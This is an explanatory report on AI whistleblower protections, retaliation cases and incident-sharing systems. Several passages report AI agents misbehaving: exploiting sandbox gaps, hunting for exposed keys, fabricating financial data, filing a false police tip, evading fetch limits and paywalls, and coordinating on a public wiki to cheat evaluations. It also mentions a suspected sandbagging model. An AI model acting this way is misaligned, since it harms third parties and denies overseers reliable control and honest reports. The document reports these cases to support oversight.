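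A worried employee may want to keep copies of the evidence at home, but OpenAI's policy lists taking company documents outside its IT system as theft, "unless protected by law". Without advice, an engineer is unlikely to know when that exception applies.

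## Reporting outside the company and protection from retaliation

Legal protection for employees who report a concern outside the company depends largely on where they work and whether the company has broken a law. Many AI hazards are not illegal, so people who report them often have little protection.

### The gap in US law

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of narrower protections. Some federal statutes protect workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. State laws protect others, and courts in many states bar employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clear public policy. But even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court would apply this public policy rule to a particular disclosure.

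California's rules matter most, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. Suppose a company releases a model even though its tests show that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. An employee who warned the government would have no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke a law or regulation.

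Lawmakers have closed this gap for other workers. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. The draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only where a company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold object that this would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies.

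Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't protect an engineer who shows officials confidential test results from a dangerous but legal model.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can silence people too. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, even using public facts. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised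 and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that they wanted AI companies to commit to four principles:

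- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the person who wants to publish may also be the one who decides that the other processes have failed.

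Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that the agreements broke its rules. But OpenAI's retreat did not change the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies in most places can still ask staff to sign very broad non-disclosure agreements. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued.

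### The rules in late 2026

| Rules | Status | Reports they protect | Who can receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies; people in the company with authority to act |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the Act | The state attorney general; federal authorities; managers and authorised investigators in the company |
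| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, including elected ones |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and a defence-bill amendment based on it | Proposed; not law as of late August 2026 | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Government bodies; people in the company |
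| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Internal channels; public authorities; the public, under some conditions |

SB 53 fills part of the gap in California. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk exists and doesn't have to identify a law that was broken. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies may not use a policy or contract to prevent such disclosures, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a report to the attorney general. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

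The protection is narrow, however. The harm must exceed the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and it must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, but it also covered contractors and had a maximum penalty of $10 million. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the penalty to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators have no protection either.

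It is also unclear what a report would achieve. The Institute for Law & AI says that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Act exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The exemption helps protect employees and trade secrets, but makes it harder for outsiders to see whether the state acted on a warning.

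SB 53 probably widened the scope of section 1102.5 as well. A large developer can now violate the Act by breaching its own safety framework, so any of its California employees could report such a breach under section 1102.5, including those whose jobs don't involve safety incidents. This brings back a milder form of the problem that Bullock and Arnold described, since employees have fewer violations to report if their company promises less in its framework.

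New York's law protects reports of danger even if they don't meet SB 53's threshold, and it covers contractors and former employees. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. Illinois has similar protection for all employees who act in good faith, although Sayidali and colleagues present New York as the exception among the states.

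Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees. A much broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three. They credit the proposals with protecting anyone who reasonably believes what they report, covering reports both inside and outside the company, and barring contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. All three proposals were still pending when they wrote in August. They also advocate for these laws, and Koch founded AIWI, the non-profit that assessed OpenAI's reporting policy.

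The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers only breaches of EU law, but it protects people more thoroughly than most American rules. It also protects contractors, job applicants and former staff. An employer who dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that the dismissal had other grounds. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an encrypted online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions.

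### One warning in three places

These differences matter a lot for the engineer who suspected a new model of holding back in a cyberattack test. Suppose Compliance has closed the case, the launch has gone ahead, and the engineer now wants to tell a public official.

In San Francisco, SB 53 covers the engineer because the job involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. A cyberattack can exceed the law's $1 billion damage threshold, as the 2017 NotPetya attack did by causing about $10 billion in damage. But the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that this model poses such a danger, and has only ambiguous results from four days' work. The law's definition also concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that only helps a human hacker may not count. The engineer could instead report a breach of OpenAI's safety framework,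 but the company may have followed it exactly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

An engineer in New York would have a better case. The law there sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and the conversation with the team lead and the report to Compliance should satisfy the duty to raise the problem with the employer first. A court could still find that a suspicion about test results did not concern a "specific" danger.

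In Dublin the engineer would have to allege a breach of law, which may be easier. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, so a badly flawed evaluation could itself be a breach. The engineer would only need reasonable grounds for believing that the information was true. An employee in California could send the same report to the AI Office, but the directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it would probably be little help to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

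If Congress passed Grassley's bill, employees across the United States would have roughly New York's standard, with national security added. Even then, protection would mostly mean the right to seek compensation or reinstatement after losing a job, and such cases can take years.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that employers or others retaliated against whistleblowers in 57% of cases if none of the unclear cases involved retaliation, and in 67% if all of them did. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker picked them at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US non-profit. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and other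 sources.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Bore a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
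| Sought anonymity | 13% |

First reports went equally to people inside and outside the organisation, but most whistleblowers had gone outside by the end. If an employer handles the first report badly, the next one may therefore go to a regulator or a newspaper. Many of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on a report, and about as many had feared retaliation. This fits the survey research in which employees cited futility more often than fear.

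The sample can't show how common retaliation is among everyone who reports a problem. It contains only people whose reports succeeded and who became well known, perhaps partly because they suffered retaliation. It leaves out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem and people whom retaliation frightened into silence. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 22% of workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. The true risk for an AI employee with a serious concern could be closer to the sample's figure or to the survey's.

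With only thirty cases, the true rate of retaliation could also be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if the lists were representative. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Beri and Baker think the figure for anonymity is especially unreliable, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. They are more confident about moral motives, because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives even among people who stood to gain financially.

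### Rewards for whistleblowers

Beri and Baker nonetheless recommend paying AI whistleblowers through a programme modelled on the SEC's. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive 10–30% of the money it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The reward has to be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and share the profit.

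The programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That figure doesn't show how much the SEC would have recovered without paying rewards, but other evidence also supports them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which payment made people more likely to report wrongdoing.

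Some of the arguments against rewards are practical. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Many critics say it has too few staff to sort through the tips, and an AI office would face the same problem with fewer experts available. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely lead to a penalty, but an honest company under investigation would still lose time and money. Payment might also discourage people who would have acted on principle, though experiments conflict on this. In 2014 Britain's financial regulators decided against rewards, having found no evidence that they produced more or better disclosures.

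Companies worry that staff will skip internal channels to claim an award, or wait while the violation grows. The SEC's rules try to prevent both by letting the agency raise an award for someone who first used the company's own system and lower it for someone who delayed unreasonably.

A larger difficulty for AI is that the reward is a share of the sanction, so a whistleblower gets nothing if a dangerous release breaks no law. Even where SB 53 applies, its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A share of 10–30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, and a single penalty of exactly $1 million would be too small to qualify under the SEC's rule. For a reward to match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk, the sanction would have to be between about $7 million and $20 million, depending on the share. Rewards are therefore more likely to help with fraud, chip smuggling or false statements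 to regulators than with most safety problems.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

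OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It cited a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

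The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's Astra model. They say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
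- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, with the knowledge of executives and board members, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and she says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

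OpenAI has not published evidence for its account, and the researchers' version also rests largely on their own word. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about a personnel matter, especially one that involves secrets. The researchers may also have broken a rule in good faith. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, which would have made the limits hard to know. In a just culture that would count in the researchers' favour, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI took it into account.

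In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah present the dismissals as proof that voluntary oversight fails. They stress that OpenAI had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks before the dismissals. They help whistleblowers and advocate regulation, and their case largely depends on the researchers' explanation for the dismissals. OpenAI says it is still committed to outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo in which a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

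There had been similar disputes before. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He later said the leak in question was a safety document that he had checked for sensitive material and shared with three outside researchers for comment. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing or subject of each dismissal invites suspicion of retaliation, but a dismissal for genuine reasons would look much the same from outside if the employee had also raised concerns.

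SB 53 may offer Korbak and Balesni little help even if their accounts are correct. METR is a private non-profit, so the law does not protect disclosures made to it. Warnings to managers could be protected, but the letter does not say that the three had reported a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. If they had, and could show that their reports contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence in court.

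The dismissals affect other staff regardless of who is right. A researcher who works with outside evaluators now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not what they did wrong. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without discussing the dismissals.

### Trade secrets and security

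Companies have good reasons to want limits on what their staff can disclose. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer, obtain the rival's secrets and claim that the engineer was protected as a whistleblower. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Some disclosures would also be dangerous, since a detailed public account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could teach someone to make one.

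Disclosure to outsiders can also do harm inside the company. If staff often gave outsiders sensitive material, such as Anthropic's unredacted risk reports, managers would show it to fewer people, and fewer employees would have the information they need to notice a danger.

Most of these objections concern who receives the information, which the law can control. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a government office or hotline with secure systems and staff who know how to handle sensitive material. If the law protected only reports to that office, companies would have less to fear from leaks to competitors. US intelligence agencies already use a version of this, in which everyone who handles a report has clearance to see it. Since 1998, agency employees have been able to take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's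 head must pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress within a week.

Protecting only reports made to one office is risky, because that office might be slow, short of experts or under political pressure to leave a company alone. The EU addresses this by protecting people who go public once the authorities have failed to act. A narrower rule could let a whistleblower approach a second cleared body, such as a legislative committee, after a fixed number of days.

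Other services help people before they disclose anything. Through AIWI's Third Opinion, an insider can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The engineer with doubts about the cyberattack test could ask how often models that mention being tested turn out to be holding back. The answer might resolve those doubts or give the engineer more confidence in reporting them. But an expert who hasn't seen the transcripts can say only whether this kind of problem is serious, not whether this model has it. Psst, a non-profit co-founded by Scorah, lets people store information in an encrypted online safe and looks for others with similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Beri and Baker also propose an official advice service, because many whistleblowers are under severe stress and AI violations are rarely clear-cut.

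### Open letters

Employees can also raise concerns publicly as a group. A company can dismiss three people much more easily than several hundred, and a letter about general risks needn't reveal any secrets.

The best-known example from 2026 is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them were from OpenAI. By September some chief executives were also calling for a slowdown. The letter may have made that easier, but so may the attack and the resignation that month of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a public warning about losing control of AI.

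Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). A former employee who offers only opinions and public facts at such a hearing needs little legal protection, unless an exit agreement forbids criticism. Someone who revealed confidential test results would need more protection. New York's law counts an elected local body as a proper recipient of disclosures, but SB 53 does not mention city councils.

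Letters seem to work best when the recipients have power to act or the signatories can threaten consequences. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Altman returned within days. In 2025, Fortune reported, a group that included former OpenAI staff urged state officials to stop the company from removing its non-profit parent's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the change. OpenAI soon agreed to leave the non-profit in charge, although the letter was only one of several sources of pressure.

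US labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. It excludes supervisors, and it is doubtful whether it covers protests about dangers to the public. Signatories therefore rely mainly on their numbers and on how hard they would be to replace. They also can't say much about any particular model. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could ask for time to make AI safer, but they could not publish the test results that worried them without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

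## Sharing incidents and near misses between organisations

Employees who sign an open letter usually can't describe the failures that worry them, but their employer can. If the employer does so promptly, other companies can check for the same fault before it causes harm. Aviation has had a system for sharing such reports since 1976, and AI companies have several newer, less complete ones.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

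On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, no system existed for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

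The FAA, the US aviation regulator, decided to set one up. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that this would stop people from trusting the system, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports, and paid for the work itself. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. A report goes through these steps:

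1. A pilot who has, for example, climbed past an assigned altitude fills in a form online or posts it on paper. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews can file too, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains.
2. Analysts with experience in aviation read the form at NASA. If it describes an accident or a crime, they pass it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. If a hazard needs quick action, such as a confusing runway sign, they send an alert to the FAA or to whoever can fix it.
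4. They may phone the pilot with questions. They then return the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, stamped with the date, and remove anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. The anonymous version can go into a public database, and NASA retells some reports in a monthly newsletter.
6. If the FAA later takes action over the same flight, the pilot can produce the stamped slip and avoid a fine or suspension.

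This immunity has limits, and the rules as a whole follow the idea of a just culture fairly closely. The pilot must have filed the report within ten days, and the violation must have been inadvertent and can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years doesn't qualify. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it can't use the report as evidence.

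NASA received about 11,000 reports a month in 2025, a rate of about 130,000 a year, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). These reports can show that a hazard exists and often how it arises. They can't show how common the hazard is, because people choose whether to file and nobody knows what share of incidents they report.

Monthly reports to a programme for members of the ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, a drop of about 30%. Flying may have become safer, but the foundation warned that staff might have been reporting a smaller share of incidents, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

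NASA has struggled to keep up with the volume of reports. Some years ago InvestigateWest, a US news site, reported that analysts read every report within three days but fully processed only about 20% of them. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, writing a summary and adding it to the public database. Funding had been flat since 1997.

### Learning from reports in nuclear plants and hospitals

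The nuclear industry's equivalent of the TWA crash was the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, where the lessons of an earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse had not reached the operators. Within months, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to stop this from happening again. INPO's staff screen events from every US plant, work out which ones matter elsewhere and send recommendations to the other plants. They then visit each plant to check whether it has acted on them.

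INPO also rates plants and tells chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one careless utility could shut down the rest. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which lets utilities be frank with one another but prevents the public from checking the institute's work.

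The system has failed at least once. After workers found the cavity in Davis-Besse's reactor lid in 2002, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience with the same kind of corrosion. All three had received warnings about it, some more than a decade earlier.

Hospitals had more trouble turning reports into action. England's national reporting system opened in 2003, and by the late 2010s staff were filing about two million reports a year. In a 2016 article, "The problem with incident reporting", Carl Macrae, a psychologist who had studied how airlines learn from close calls, argued that health services had misread the aviation model. They copied its most visible part, collecting reports, but paid too little attention to investigation and follow-up. Managers often treated a rising count as an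 achievement, whereas the airlines Macrae had studied treated a report mainly as a reason to investigate.

A high number of reported errors can be a good sign, as in Edmondson's hospital units, but patients benefit only if someone makes changes in response. INPO's visits to nuclear plants address this problem, and AI companies have nothing like them.

### What counts as a near miss in AI

In AI, a near miss is a failure or misbehaviour that a safeguard or luck kept from doing harm. Some examples:

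- While reviewing its recent tests, Anthropic found that it had set up several isolated test environments incorrectly and that models had made use of the gaps. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports, none of this compromised any outside system.
- An OpenAI model that could not retrieve some information searched public code on GitHub for other people's exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally made up earnings data. Anyone who had relied on the figures could have lost money.
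- A hospital's AI assistant suggests ten times the correct dose, and a pharmacist notices. This case is imaginary, but it is the kind that a deployer will see and a developer will not.

Air traffic controllers can more easily decide what to report, because rules state how far apart two aircraft must stay. AI companies have no comparable threshold. A model that cheats on a coding task might be showing an early sign of something serious or doing what models have done for years. Reporting every such case would make the important ones hard to find, but reporting only those that look serious depends on the company's own judgement, which normalisation of deviance distorts.

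### Five routes for AI reports

Organisations can currently share AI incidents in five main ways. Only the Californian and European routes are compulsory.

| Route | Who reports, and what | To whom, and how soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, starting by January 2027 |
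| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on severity | Nothing by default |
| Public incident databases | Anyone may submit an event, usually from a news story | The database's editors; no deadline | The entries |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies may share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities | Other members; no public deadline | Very little |
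| Reports from outside researchers | Anyone who finds a flaw may report it | Usually the developer; no general deadline | Whatever the researcher or developer publishes |

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report under SB 53 involve actual harm. A loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The fourth kind is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

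California's first AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but that August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, which revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

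Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state. They will rarely know enough to do so, and they can't read the companies' reports, which are exempt from public-records requests.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice that most large developers have signed sets deadlines in days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the limits as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have a similar duty, but it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

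Public databases are the easiest source of incident reports to use, but the least complete. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, have catalogued more than a thousand events, and the OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news coverage. Engineers can search either one for failures in systems like their own. But near misses inside companies almost never make the news, and a month with many entries in either database may reflect only journalists' interests.

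Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in frontier models. This arrangement is AI's closest equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because warnings go to the people best able to use them. But the Forum has no inspectors, developers don't have to join, and members publish so little about what they exchange that outsiders can't tell whether it works.

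"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that outside researchers who find a flaw in a general-purpose model often don't know whom to tell. They may also lose their accounts or be sued for testing it. Many flaws affect several companies' models, yet a report normally reaches only one company. The paper proposes a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than security bugs and promise not to punish good-faith testing, and a central office that sends each report to every affected developer. That office would have helped Shane Jones, whose warning about Copilot Designer went from Microsoft to OpenAI and got no answer.

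On both compulsory routes, the company decides whether an incident is reportable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how its staff investigate an incident and then analyse whether it meets the legal criteria. If they decide it does not, the company need not tell anyone outside.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent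 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found it in the website's records, listed as spam, so no detective had seen it (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published the case with others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

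- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on what Claude could fetch

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

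A good reporting system would produce much of this. Anthropic looked for the failures itself, described them although no US law seems to have required it to, and stopped the activity that caused them. Other companies can learn from the Philadelphia case that a list of forbidden actions will have gaps.

But none of the five routes revealed the case. SB 53 did not apply, because nobody died or was injured. A database could list the tip only after Anthropic had published it, and the police could not report a flaw in the system because they did not know it had contacted them. A deadline that runs from discovery would not necessarily have helped either. If Anthropic had found the tip on 1 October, it could have waited until 16 October and still met a 15-day limit. Such deadlines do not make companies detect incidents sooner, and they can give companies a reason not to look very hard.

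### OpenAI's late disclosures

OpenAI's delays are harder to excuse, because its staff knew about one incident for weeks. In spring 2026, its agents had been using DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years, and the agents left roughly 17,000 posts there, many with tips on how to cheat in the evaluations they were taking. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published the story on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

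Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the "wiki incident" for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, 2026).

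In its defence, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as an example of misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow human intentions, and had already published research on similar examples. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting them. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which does set deadlines, but concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the EU promptly or only after the story broke.

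Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, infers from visits to the wiki by OpenAI's computers that the company knew about it before the Hugging Face attack. If so, OpenAI could have warned other developers that agents on ordinary search tasks were cooperating through public websites, and those developers could have searched their own records. Mowshowitz concludes that disclosure of such events must be mandatory.

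Publicity does seem to prompt this kind of search. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI made public its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that several of its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published a transcript from one of these tests so that others could build on its analysis. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic's, but it suggests how useful a quick warning could be.

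OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the framework works. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. They publish ready cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which will often involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed time limit. An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

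That last provision is better than OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns, which offers no appeal. Six business days is also quicker than California's limit, and the framework covers odd behaviour that has harmed nobody. The framework's weakness is that OpenAI chooses the track for each incident. The Hugging Face attack would surely have gone on the slowest track, and the wiki incident might have too, since it involved someone else's website.

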